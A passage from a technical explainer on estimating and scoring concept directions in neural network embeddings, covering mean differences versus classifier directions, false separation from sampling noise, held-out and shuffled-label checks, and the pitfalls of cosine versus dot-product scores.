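This is the covariance between each channel and the filter's output, divided by the variance of that output. For the striped photographs, with groups of equal size, Σ_all has 1.25 and 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Multiplying it by (1, −0.8) gives (0.61, 0), and the variance of the filter's output is also 0.61, so the pattern is (1, 0). The conversion has undone the multiplication by the inverse covariance and returned the mean difference. The filter and the pattern point the same way for every possible signal only if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Haufe and colleagues consider this condition unrealistic for brain recordings, and it is hardly more plausible for neural networks.

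The conversion can't correct a poor filter, because the pattern describes whatever the filter extracts. If the filter detects background grass instead of horses, the result is the pattern for grass. Neuroscientists still use the method. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings because raw weights can be large for sources that only help cancel correlated noise.

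The choice between pattern and filter also matters when deleting a concept from a network. For the striped photographs, removing the component along the pattern (1, 0) leaves only the contrast feature, which has the same mean in both groups. Removing the component along the filter (1, −0.8) leaves the groups about 0.47 standard deviations apart, so a new linear classifier could still partly distinguish them. A deletion can be incomplete even if no linear classifier can detect the concept afterwards. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that projecting a concept out of an image network's embeddings can leave information about it in their covariance, which a quadratic classifier can recover.

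### Tests against known directions

Pahde and colleagues applied the distinction to concept directions. Their pattern-CAV starts from a regression that predicts each number in the embedding *u* from the label *t*, the reverse of what a classifier does. The model is *u* = *t*·*h* + *b*, and the least-squares solution for *h* is the covariance between *u* and *t* divided by the variance of *t*. With labels 1 and 0 and a share *p* of positives, the covariance is *p*(1 − *p*)(m₊ − m₋) and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so *h* = m₊ − m₋, the mean difference.

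They prove that two common properties of data pull classifiers away from the concept's direction. One is correlated noise. If the concept moves embeddings along the first axis, and a distractor varies along a line in the direction (sin τ, cos τ), the weights with the least noise for a given gap between the groups are proportional to

(1, −sin τ · cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)),

where σ² is the variance of the remaining, uncorrelated noise. With a distractor at 45 degrees and σ² = 1/8, this gives the (1, −0.8) of the striped photographs. They show that both logistic regression and support vector machines prefer such weights on average to those along the true direction, though the proof for support vector machines requires separable groups and enough examples. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and a hundred additional distractors, the mean difference stayed close to the true direction and the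 support vector machine did not.

The other property is scale. Enlarging a feature's values, as in the earlier example, enlarges that feature's part of the mean difference but shrinks its weight in an unpenalized logistic regression. If the stripe feature's values are 1,000 times larger, the weights (1, −0.8) become (0.001, −0.8), which is almost perpendicular to the concept's direction. Rescaling the features before training helps, but Pahde and colleagues say analysts commonly skip this step. In their experiments, rescaling improved the classifier directions, but they were still less accurate than the mean difference.

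To test this on real networks, they used concepts whose true directions they could compute. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in the ISIC 2019 skin collection, and brightened 20% of the images from one age group in a collection of children's hand X-rays. They also generated FunnyBirds, cartoon birds whose parts they could swap. For every test image, they could then produce one version with the concept and one without. The difference between the two versions' embeddings is the true direction for that image. They scored each estimated direction by its average cosine similarity to these true directions and by how well the projection scores separated images with the concept from images without it.

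In VGG16, an older image network with 13 convolutional layers, the mean difference was closer to the true direction than the support vector machine's direction was, at every layer and for all three datasets, even though the support vector machine separated the images better. Other networks showed the same trend. This is the trade-off expected from the two-number case. An analyst who picks the direction with the best separation can therefore choose the one further from the true concept direction.

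The comparison somewhat favors the mean difference, because Pahde and colleagues define the true direction as a displacement between embeddings, and a mean difference is an average displacement. If they had defined it as the direction that best detects the concept, the classifier would have won. But their definition suits any use that moves an embedding along the direction to imitate adding the concept, including the TCAV score.

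The FunnyBirds test addresses that use directly. Each of ten classes has one defining part, such as a red wing of a particular shape, and the other parts vary at random. A network that recognizes the class must use this part, so the TCAV score should be far from the neutral value of 0.5. With the mean difference, the score was as far from 0.5 as possible for every class in both VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. With classifier directions, the average distance was smaller, even though most of the classifiers were over 90% accurate on new images. In ResNet18, all the methods reached the maximum distance. The measure ignores sign, so a score of 0 would also count as the maximum, even though it would mean that the part always counts against its own class. However, Pahde and colleagues show maps for several birds in which the mean difference finds a positive effect in the right place.

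They also used the directions to repair networks that had learned to treat the timestamp as a sign of melanoma. They trained each network further with a penalty on sensitivity along the estimated direction, then tested it on images that all carried the timestamp.

| Network | Accuracy before repair | After repair, four classifier directions | After repair, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.30–0.37 | 0.69 |
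| ResNet50 | 0.51 | 0.58–0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.72 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.67 | 0.61–0.72 | 0.73 |

Repair with the mean difference lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points on images without the timestamp. The gain is large for VGG16 and modest for the other networks, and the lead over the best classifier direction is statistically significant only for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. All the methods reached similar accuracy when the artifact was a real one, the sticking plasters in some skin photographs. The evidence is therefore strong that the mean difference gives a better direction, but weaker that it helps in practice, where the benefit varies a lot with the network.

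### Encoding and decoding directions

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) gives each concept two vectors instead of one. The *encoding direction* is the vector that the concept adds to an embedding, scaled by how strongly the concept is present. The *decoding direction* is the vector whose dot product with the embedding recovers that scale factor. In this scheme, the mean difference estimates an encoding direction, and an ordinary CAV approximates a decoding direction.

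The encoding and decoding directions differ even without noise when the encoding directions of different concepts aren't perpendicular. Suppose "boat" has the encoding direction (1, 0) and "sky" has (0.8, 0.6). The decoding direction for "boat" must give 1 for a full-strength boat and 0 for sky, so it is (1, −1.33). An image patch with only sky has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and one with a half-strength boat and no sky has (0.5, 0). Projecting onto the encoding direction gives a "boat" score of 0.8 for the sky patch and 0.5 for the boat patch. Projecting onto the decoding direction gives 0 and 0.5, which match the amount of boat in each patch.

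For changing the embedding, however, (1, 0) is the better direction, because adding it adds one unit of boat and nothing else. Adding the decoding direction (1, −1.33) adds 2.78 units of boat and removes 2.22 units of sky. If the network's output depends on sky, an analyst who tests it this way will wrongly attribute the effect of sky to boats. Doumanoglou and colleagues criticize many earlier methods for using decoding directions for such tasks.

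They learn the pairs of decoding and encoding directions without labels. They group patch embeddings by direction by training a set of linear detectors so that each patch activates only a few of them. The detectors' weights are the decoding directions. An estimator that extends earlier work on single concepts then derives the matching encoding directions from the detectors and the embeddings. The training also uses the network's own weights to encourage the detectors' outputs to be uncertain for the same embeddings as the network's predictions.

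On synthetic data, the method recovered the true pairs. On real image networks, its decoding directions often scored higher on interpretability measures than those of other unsupervised methods. The method does not require anyone to guess a concept in advance or collect examples of it, but someone still has to look at what each detector responds to and name it. The method may also miss a concept of interest. Pahde and colleagues ran into both problems with an older unsupervised method. Its best direction for the timestamp was more accurate than the support vector machine's but less accurate than the mean difference, and they could identify it only because they already knew the answer.

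### Which direction to use for a ranking

Ranking inputs by projection score is a decoding task, which favours the classifier direction. Pahde and colleagues agree that this direction may be better for deciding whether a concept is present. They give the example of a concept bottleneck model, which scores an input on a list of concepts and then predicts the class from those scores. Errors in direction do little harm there because the final step can adjust for them.

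Chen's plots nevertheless score patients along a difference of means, and so decode with an encoding direction. *ConEx* also uses a mean difference, to highlight the parts of an image that show a concept. The mean difference has no penalty to tune and needs no estimate of Σ, which cannot be inverted directly when an embedding has thousands of dimensions and the analyst has a hundred examples. It also tends to change less when the examples change, which is why *ConEx* uses it. However, anything else that moves embeddings in a similar direction also raises the score, as contrast and sky do above.

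The mean difference also includes any other feature whose average differs between the two sets, such as brightness. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) give the example of beards and neckties, which often appear together in photographs of men and end up with similar directions. Neither method helps when a concept follows a curve or fills a region of the embedding space.

Computing both directions takes little extra work, since they use the same embeddings. If the directions are nearly parallel, the choice hardly matters. Otherwise, the analyst can rank the same held-out inputs along each direction and look at those whose ranks differ most. Among the striped photographs, these would be the ones with extreme contrast, which would reveal the distractor.

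## Sampling noise and false separation

Even a random split of photographs gives a direction along which the two halves differ on average. When the embedding has thousands of dimensions and the analyst has only a hundred examples, that direction will also separate the halves cleanly, and a plot of the projections will look convincing.

### Separating any labels

A straight line can separate three points in a plane however they are labelled with two labels, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. With four points this can fail. If they form a square and only opposite corners share a label, no straight line separates the two groups. In general, a linear classifier in *d* dimensions can separate *n* points under every possible labelling when *n* ≤ *d* + 1 and the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on. Random points almost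 always meet this condition, but a duplicated photograph breaks it because both copies have the same embedding.

The proof is short. Ask for a classifier whose output is exactly 1 for every positive example and exactly −1 for every comparison example. This gives *n* equations,

w · uᵢ + b = tᵢ,

with d + 1 unknowns: the *d* weights and the constant *b*. When the points are in general position, the equations don't contradict each other as long as n ≤ d + 1, so a solution exists for any labels.

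This solution gives all the positive examples one score and all the comparison examples another. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) recounts that Ahn and Marron observed this effect, called data piling, in 2010. Support vector machines produce it partially, because all the examples on one side's margin project to a single value (*Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, 2017). Two narrow spikes in a plot of the training examples' scores therefore probably result from an excess of dimensions rather than a sharply defined concept.

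Experiments with CAVs usually use far fewer examples than the limit. Martin (2019), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, used 50 concept images and 50 random ones with Inception v3, an image network whose layers have between 81,920 and 352,800 dimensions. At any of these layers, a linear classifier could fit all 2¹⁰⁰ ways of labelling the hundred images. Having slightly more examples than dimensions doesn't help much. Even with 2(d + 1) examples in d dimensions, or 4,098 examples for an embedding with 2,048 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate exactly half of all labellings.

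### The gap in pure noise

The mean difference also separates noise, even though it doesn't search for a separating boundary. Suppose we draw *n* embeddings whose *d* numbers are all independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. We label a random half of them "positive" and compute v = m₊ − m₋.

1. Each group mean averages n/2 embeddings, so each of its numbers has variance 2/n.
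2. Each number in *v* is the difference of two such averages, so it has variance 4/n.
3. The squared length of *v* adds up *d* squares that average 4/n each. It is therefore about 4d/n, and the length is about 2√(d/n).
4. The group means differ by exactly *v*, so the gap between them along *v* equals the length of *v*.
5. In normally distributed data, the scatter around the group means is independent of the means themselves. The standard deviation within each group along *v* is therefore still about 1.

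The two groups are thus about 2√(d/n) standard deviations apart. With d = 2,048 and n = 100, that is about 9 standard deviations. The most extreme of 50 normally distributed values typically lies about 2.2 standard deviations from the mean, so the plot would show two clusters with a gap of more than four standard deviations between them.

Held-out points had no influence on *v*, so their scores along it have mean 0 whatever their labels, and the expected gap between the groups is zero. With 50 held-out points in each group, the gap has a standard error of √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2, so a gap of 0.3 would be unremarkable but a gap of 9 would be practically impossible.

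Real embeddings are less extreme because some directions vary much more than others. If the noise has covariance Σ, the same steps give a gap of roughly 2√(d_eff/n), where

d_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This *effective dimension* equals *d* when all directions vary equally and shrinks when a few dominate. If a layer with 2,048 numbers had an effective dimension of 100, the gap for 100 examples would be about 2 standard deviations. That is less absurd than 9, and for that reason easier to mistake for a real concept.

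Now suppose the concept is real and shifts embeddings by 2 standard deviations along one direction. An analyst who knew that direction could classify 84% of the examples correctly. The noise in *v* is still there, so the gap along *v* between the examples that defined it is about √(2² + 4d/n), while the gap on held-out points is about 2²/√(2² + 4d/n). For 2,048 independent dimensions:

| Examples | Gap on own examples, no concept | Gap on own examples, real concept | Gap on held-out points, real concept |
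|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.05 | 9.27 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 2.86 | 3.49 | 1.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 2.20 | 1.82 |

With 100 examples, the gap on the examples used to estimate the direction is 9.05 without a real concept and 9.27 with one, a difference too small to see in a plot. The held-out gap is small, but it is the informative one. It still understates the concept's effect, because most of the estimated direction is noise.

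### Circular analysis and Chen's three-way split

Plotting the examples that defined a direction is *circular analysis*, which means using the same data to select something and then to analyse the selection. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) also call this "double dipping". They ran widely used brain-imaging analyses on noise and found spurious effects, including in analyses of patterns across many measurements, which are the most similar to concept directions.

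A simulation by MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows that selecting a brain region using one comparison can distort another. The simulation selects a region that responds more strongly to condition A than to condition D. In the same data, the region also appears to respond more strongly to A than to B (p < 0.01), although the simulated difference between A and B is zero. Noise that happened to raise the response to A made the region more likely to be selected, and the same noise inflated the difference between A and B. The effect disappears when independent data define the region.

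Chen avoids circularity by dividing the data into three parts, which for the 8,873 hospital patients have roughly these sizes:

- about 6,200 patients (70%) to train the network, including those used to tune its settings
- about 665 patients (a quarter of the rest) to estimate the anchor directions
- about 2,000 patients to make the plots and run the statistical tests.

Separating the second and third parts removes the false gap derived above. The first part is kept separate for a different reason: training fits the function φ to the training patients, so each of their embeddings depends on all of their data. Chen notes that these embeddings are no longer guaranteed to be independent, as clustering methods and significance tests generally assume. A network that has partly memorized its training inputs may also arrange them more neatly than new ones. Chen requires users who supply their own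 concept examples to collect them independently of the inputs in the plots.

The false gap would have been small here anyway. The embeddings had at most 10 dimensions, so with 665 patients in two equal groups, the noise gap would be at most 2√(10/665), or about 0.25 standard deviations. The same split matters far more for an image network with 2,048 dimensions and 100 examples.

Differences between clusters can persist in held-out data even when the clusters don't reflect natural groups. Clustering algorithms form groups that differ, so they can divide a cloud of points that has no natural groups. For example, cutting a bell curve down the middle gives two halves whose means are 1.6 standard deviations apart, and new points divided by the same cut show the same gap. A relationship with a variable not used in the clustering, such as a patient's age or survival time, is more useful evidence.

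A split must also keep related examples on the same side. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing*, warn against counting repeated measurements of one person as separate people. With 10 participants, a correlation must reach 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. Measuring each participant twice and wrongly counting the results as 20 participants lowers that threshold to 0.44. Similarly, ten crops from each of ten photographs are closer to ten examples than to a hundred. If crops of one photograph end up on both sides of the split, the "held-out" test is partly circular.

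### How quickly a direction settles

More examples reduce the noise, and random examples are usually the easiest to add. Wenkmann and Garreau prove how fast the noise falls as random examples are added. They keep *n* concept examples fixed, redraw *N* random ones, and measure a CAV's variability by summing the variances of its components over the redraws.

For the mean difference, the result follows in one step. The concept mean is fixed, and the mean of *N* independent random embeddings with covariance Σ has covariance Σ/N. The variability is therefore exactly

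tr(Σ)/N.

Doubling the number of random examples halves the variance. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so halving the error takes four times as many examples.

Logistic regression has no such shortcut. Write β_N for the CAV that it gives with *N* random examples and a penalty on large weights. The main theorem states that √N(β_N − β_∞) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance, where β_∞ is a limiting vector. With a further technical condition, the variance again falls as 1/N. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

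- Random embeddings surround the concept's mean, so that a fixed minimum share of them lies beyond it in every direction.
- The classifier's constant term falls at a suitable rate as the random examples outnumber the concept examples.
- The CAV converges to some β_∞.
- Very large embeddings are rare enough. This holds for any bounded or normally distributed embeddings.

The result depends heavily on the third assumption. The theorem shows how fast a CAV settles if it does settle, but doesn't show that it will.

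Wenkmann and Garreau estimated directions for striped, zigzagged and dotted textures in image networks, and for "male" and "female" in a small network that predicts income from census records. They also estimated directions for sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives in two language models, and for the same three textures in two models that combine images with text. For each setting, they increased *N* from 10 to 300 and computed 50 CAVs at each value. They report that variability falls approximately as 1/*N* in every setting.

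How closely the variability follows a 1/N law depends on the method used to compute the CAV. The fitted curves have the form a/N + b, where N is the number of random examples and *b* is a floor that adding more examples doesn't remove. For one layer of ResNet-50, the curves imply that going from 10 to 300 random examples cuts the variability by 95% for the mean difference, 86% for logistic regression and only 37% for a classifier trained with the support vector machine's loss, compared with 97% under an exact 1/N law. The standard software trains that last classifier with a randomized procedure, which may explain part of the floor. Martin found that changing only the random seed of this procedure could give surprisingly different CAVs from identical examples.

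They advise anyone who needs a stable direction to use the mean difference with as many random examples as computing time allows. In their tests on census records, the mean difference had the lowest variability for a given amount of computing time, and they cite an estimate that it is about 46 times faster than logistic regression. The number of examples required varies with the network and the layer, so an analyst can't just copy it from another study. TCAV scores may not stabilize in the same way, because they count only whether each input's sensitivity is positive, and sensitivities near zero can keep changing sign.

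Martin's experiments had led to similar advice. At a late layer of Inception v3, the TCAV scores for stripes and zebras had a standard deviation of 0.284 across different random sets and training splits. Averaging 100 classifiers reduced this to 0.166, and using the mean difference instead reduced it to 0.085. Increasing the number of random images from 50 to 500 reduced it further, to 0.042. At an earlier layer, the mean difference gave a standard deviation of 0.012 with 50 random images and 0.010 with 500.

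However, a large random set doesn't reduce the noise from the positive examples. In the pure-noise example, the expected squared length of *v* is d(1/n + 1/N), where *n* is now the number of positive examples. With 50 positives, the false gap is 9 standard deviations if there are 50 random examples, and still √(2,048/50), or 6.4, if the supply of random examples is unlimited. The limiting direction β_∞ likewise depends on the particular set of concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau found that larger concept sets generally gave steadier directions.

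### Checking a direction for noise

**Held-out separation.** The basic check is to score held-out examples and measure the gap between the groups, or the share that a threshold classifies correctly. When examples are scarce, the analyst can cross-validate by dividing them into, say, five parts, estimating the direction from four, scoring the fifth, and repeating until every example has a score from a direction it didn't influence. Because the five directions differ slightly, measuring the separation within each part is safer than pooling the scores.

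Numerical measures are more reliable here than visual impressions. Martin sorted pictures by their similarity to various CAVs and warned that people are prone to confirmation bias when viewing the results. A viewer who expects stripes may well find something stripe-like in the three highest-ranked pictures out of several hundred.

**Shuffled labels.** To estimate how much separation chance alone would produce, the analyst pools the two sets, then many times over reassigns the labels at random and repeats the whole procedure. If 9 out of 999 shuffles separate held-out examples at least as well as the real labels do, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01. For the real concept with 100 examples, shuffled labels would also give gaps of around 9.05 in the plot of the defining examples, so the observed gap of 9.27 would be only slightly larger than chance produces.

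The shuffled runs have to repeat every choice the analyst made by looking at the labels. If the analyst tried 20 layers and reported the best one, each shuffled run should also try 20 layers and keep the best. Otherwise, the best of 20 results on the real labels is compared with single results on shuffled labels, which makes the real separation look more unusual than it is.

As a related control, Martin trained classifiers to tell one set of random images from another and reported that they learned nothing meaningful. Kim and colleagues base their significance test for TCAV scores on a similar comparison with random sets.

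Shuffling tests whether there is any signal, but a direction can pass that test and still be mostly noise. To measure how much is noise, the analyst splits both the positive set and the comparison set in half, estimates one direction from each pair of halves, and computes the cosine similarity between the two directions. If the data are pure noise, the expected cosine is zero, with a typical deviation of about 1/√d_eff. For the real concept in the table, the cosine would be about 0.02 with 100 examples in total, 0.20 with 1,000 and 0.71 with 10,000.

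These values look worse than they are, because each half has only half the data. If the two halves of a mean difference have cosine *r*, the direction from all the examples has a cosine of about

√(2r/(1 + r))

with the direction that unlimited examples of the same kind would give. A split-half cosine of 0.20 therefore corresponds to about 0.58, and 0.71 corresponds to 0.91.

Comparing directions computed from two halves of the data is a fair test of stability only if the halves share no examples. Suppose an analyst labels 50 randomly chosen photographs "striped", compares them with 500 random photographs, and then repeats the comparison with another 500. Even if the groups differ only by noise, the two directions would have a cosine of about 0.91, because both reflect the accidental features of the same 50 photographs. Redrawing only the random examples can therefore make a meaningless direction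 look stable.

A network with random weights can also separate held-out examples, because some of the separation comes from the inputs rather than from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

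The modern equivalent in the paper uses BERT, a language model, with random, untrained weights. Given the embeddings of 300 film reviews, a simple probe predicted better than chance whether a review was positive, even in cross-validation. This needn't be sampling noise, because even a random network gives different words different embeddings, and the words in a review carry information about the reviewer's opinion. The probe's success would be misleading only if it were taken as evidence that the network had learned about sentiment.

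*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with randomized weights. For probes, this eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced many of the remaining effects. Shuffling labels can't replace this control because it also destroys the real relationship between the words and the labels.

### Stable directions that are still wrong

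Held-out accuracy and the other checks can all miss a direction that represents something accompanying the concept. If every striped photograph in the collection is brighter than the others, directions fitted to separate halves of the collection agree because both halves contain the same bias. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to brightness as well as to stripes, so a direction that tracks brightness can still outperform the shuffled baseline. More examples with the same bias only make the estimate of the mixture of stripes and brightness more precise. Wenkmann and Garreau similarly warn that a larger concept set can still represent the intended concept poorly.

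The method of estimation also affects where a direction settles. If random embeddings are normally distributed with mean μ and covariance Σ, the limiting equations in Wenkmann and Garreau's proof for logistic regression give

β_∞ = (Σ + (λ/n)I)⁻¹(m₊ − μ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as the ridge regression weights, so it generally points away from m₊ − μ, where the mean difference settles. Unlike Pahde and colleagues, Wenkmann and Garreau found that the different methods gave very similar CAVs in their own experiments. Adding random examples makes each method agree more closely with itself, but it doesn't make the methods agree with each other.

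Resampling one collection can't reveal a bias that all of its examples share, but comparing it with a second collection can. If the directions estimated from two collections each have a high split-half cosine but a low cosine with each other, sampling noise doesn't explain the disagreement, and the analyst should look for differences in what the collections contain.

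## Scoring inputs by dot product or cosine

Once analysts have chosen a direction, they usually score inputs along it by dot product or cosine similarity. Either score can use the raw embeddings or *centred* ones, which have the mean embedding subtracted. These choices can reverse a ranking of inputs even when the direction is exactly right.

### Four scores

Here *u* is an input's embedding, *v* is the concept direction, and ū is the mean embedding of a reference sample. The last two columns show the scores for two inputs, A at (3, 4) and B at (1, 0), with *v* = (1, 0) and ū = (2, 0).

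| Score | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dot product | v · u | 3 | 1 |
| centred dot product | v · (u − ū) | 1 | −1 |
| cosine | v · u / (‖v‖‖u‖) | 0.6 | 1 |
| centred cosine | v · (u − ū) / (‖v‖‖u − ū‖) | 0.24 | −1 |

A leads by either dot product, B leads by cosine, and A leads again once the cosine is centred.

Centring can't change a dot-product ranking, because v · (u − ū) = v · u − v · ū, and the last term is the same for every input. It can change a cosine ranking, because it changes the length and angle of each input by different amounts. Here A moves to (1, 4), which is still on the positive side of v, while B moves to (−1, 0), which points opposite to v.

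The dot product measures how far an input lies along the direction. The squared cosine is the share of the embedding's squared length that lies along it, which is 36% for A and 100% for B. If *v* stands for "striped", A could be a boldly striped scarf in a busy street and B a faint stripe on a blank wall. A has the larger dot product because its stripes are stronger, but B has the larger cosine because the picture contains little else. The cosine is useful when something irrelevant, such as a feature of the photograph, scales the whole embedding up or down. However, any unrelated content in the picture also lowers the cosine.

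The dot product is also preferable for a classifier direction because the classifier's output is w · u + b, so ranking inputs by dot product orders them by the classifier's confidence that they show the concept. Ranking by cosine can give a different order. A positive cosine also doesn't mean that the classifier would accept the input, because the cosine leaves out the constant b.

### Centred cosine and lost length

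Chen's plots use the centred cosine, which measures directions from ū, the mean embedding of the same patients who provide the anchor directions. A patient scores 1 if their embedding differs from ū in the same direction as the group's mean does.

The score ignores how far the patient's embedding is from ū. In the example with ū = (2, 0), inputs at (2.01, 0) and (100, 0) both score 1, while an input at (1.99, 0) scores −1 even though it is nearly identical to the first. Chen proves that in the extreme case, where embeddings vary only in their first number and every other number is zero, the only possible scores are −1 and 1. When embeddings differ mainly in length, the scores clump near those two values.

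This happened with the network for severely ill hospital patients. Many patients had scores near −1 or 1, so a heatmap of their clinical features effectively had only two usable columns. It could show that patients at one end were older than those at the other, but not whether age rose steadily in between.

Chen's remedy is to change the network so that its last step before the output layer divides each embedding by its length. The embeddings then lie on a sphere of radius one and their mean lies inside it, so a line drawn outwards from the mean in any direction meets the sphere exactly once. An embedding's direction from the mean therefore identifies it completely, although a single score still keeps only part of that information.

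If all embeddings have length one, the uncentred dot product and cosine rank them identically, but subtracting the mean first can change the cosine ranking. Suppose the mean is (0.8, 0) and the direction is (0, 1). The embedding (0, 1) has a higher dot product than (0.8, 0.6), but its cosine after centring is only 0.78, compared with 1 for (0.8, 0.6).

Even with the constraint, scores can still bunch together if nearly all the embeddings point the same way. Chen suggests adding a term to the training objective that spreads the embeddings over the sphere, and cites research in which such a term also improved accuracy.

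The constraint did not reduce accuracy here. The concordance index, which is roughly the share of pairs of patients whom a network puts in the right order of survival, was 0.617 with the constraint and 0.615 without it. The plots also showed the same main findings, with older patients with cancer and short predicted survival at one end and younger patients without cancer at the other. But similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that the two networks arrange patients in the same way, so a plot of the constrained network explains only that network. That is fine for a developer who can choose the design, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a network that a hospital already uses.

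For an existing network, the simplest alternative is the centred dot product divided by the length of *v*, which keeps the distance from the mean and requires no retraining. However, a few patients with unusually long embeddings can widen the range of scores so much that everyone else falls in a small part of it.

### A few dimensions that dominate

A cosine adds up one term for each dimension of the embedding, and these terms can be very unequal. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied four older language models with 768 dimensions each, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They measured how much each dimension contributed to the average cosine between the embeddings of 500,000 random pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia. In GPT-2's final layer, three dimensions contributed 97% of the average cosine. In two of XLNet's layers, a single dimension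 contributed over 99%. In two older sets of word embeddings, no dimension contributed more than about 11%.

A large average contribution is not necessarily harmful, because a dimension with the same large value for every input pushes all the cosines towards 1 but does little to distinguish between inputs. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the largest contributors and checked how well the remaining dimensions predicted the original cosines. In one late layer of BERT, the 767 dimensions left after removing one explained only 5% of the variation. In GPT-2's final layer, they removed three dimensions, and the rest explained 23%.

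These "rogue dimensions" responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. They also affected the models' predictions less than their share of the cosine suggests. When the researchers set the dominant dimensions of GPT-2's or XLNet's final layer to zero, the models' word predictions barely changed. The mismatch was smaller in BERT.

These experiments compared tokens with one another, but a dominant dimension can also distort comparisons with a concept direction. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, a nuisance feature with a standard deviation of 100 and a stripe feature with a standard deviation of 1. Even if the direction is exactly (0, 1), the nuisance feature affects the cosine through the length of the embedding. A photograph at (100, 1) has a cosine of 0.01, while one at (10, 0.5) has a cosine of 0.05 and ranks higher despite having half the stripe value. The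 dot product avoids this problem because it doesn't divide by the embedding's length.

The nuisance feature can also affect the direction itself, and then both scores can mislead. With 50 striped and 50 unstriped photographs, the two averages of the nuisance feature typically differ by about 100 × √(2/50) = 20 by chance. If stripes raise the stripe feature by 1, the mean difference is about (20, 1), a direction that ranks photographs almost entirely by the nuisance feature.

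Centring removes a dimension's offset but leaves its spread unchanged. *Standardizing* corrects both by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel tested how well cosines between words matched human similarity ratings after each correction. Standardizing worked best of the methods they tried and improved agreement everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centring alone helped in most cases, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have very high variance.

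Standardizing also changes the direction. In the stripe example, the mean difference becomes about (0.2, 1). In terms of the original numbers, standardizing first and then taking dot products with the mean difference amounts to scoring with

D⁻¹(m₊ − m₋),

where *D* contains the variance of each dimension and zeros elsewhere. This resembles the ideal classifier's weights, Σ⁻¹(m₊ − m₋), but ignores the correlations between dimensions. Someone who standardizes has therefore moved part of the way from a mean difference towards a classifier, with some of the same benefits and drawbacks. One drawback is that a dimension that hardly varies and holds only noise now counts as much as any other.

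How much this matters depends on the model. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that GPT-2 has 41% of its variance in one coordinate, and that pairs of random sentences have an average cosine of 0.996. Other text encoders, such as BGE-large, spread their variance much more evenly. Newer language models differ just as widely. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest values in Llama-3-8B reached only 30–40. One or two directions can account for most of the variance in the middle layers of models that have very large values there, while models without them need hundreds.

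Image networks have the problem too. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) describes outlier embeddings with very large values in the same few dimensions, which gives them high cosine similarity even when they come from different pictures. A quick check for any network is to rank the inputs again without the few dimensions that contribute most to the scores. If the order changes completely, those dimensions mostly determined the original ranking.

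### Why scores don't compare

The same cosine can indicate different amounts of similarity in different embedding spaces, because the size of a typical cosine depends on the number of dimensions, d. For random vectors spread evenly in all directions, the cosine has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. That is 0.32 in ten dimensions, the most that Chen's patient embeddings have, and 0.022 in 2,048 dimensions. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore unremarkable in ten dimensions but more than 13 standard deviations from zero in 2,048.

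*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) confirms this shrinkage in simulations and concludes that cosine rankings become unstable in high dimensions. The shrinkage alone doesn't show that, because dividing every score by ten, for example, leaves the order unchanged. A ranking becomes unstable only if the differences between the inputs' scores shrink faster than the noise in those scores.

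The average cosine between embeddings depends on the model as well as the number of dimensions. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) compares language models whose input embeddings all have 1,024 dimensions. The average cosine between two of these embeddings was 0.12 in t5-large and 0.32 in roberta-large. The same score can therefore be well above average in one model and below average in another.

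Comparing scores across layers of one network is no safer. Values in Llama-3-8B grow gradually from layer to layer, so a dot product that rises with depth may reflect only this growth. Scores for two concepts at the same layer aren't directly comparable either. A dot product is proportional to the length of *v*, so replacing a mean difference with a shorter anchor direction lowers every score. The cosine removes that effect, but inputs still tend to get larger cosines, positive or negative, along directions in which the embeddings vary a lot. A photograph that scores 0.3 for "striped" and 0.2 for "dotted" therefore isn't necessarily more striped than dotted.

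Percentiles within a reference sample are easier to interpret, but they depend on how common each concept is. If 40% of the sample has stripes and 1% has dots, a photograph at the 90th percentile on both scales probably has stripes but not dots. To compare the two concepts, the analyst would need to estimate how likely each one is at a given score, using labelled held-out photographs.

### Searching pathology images

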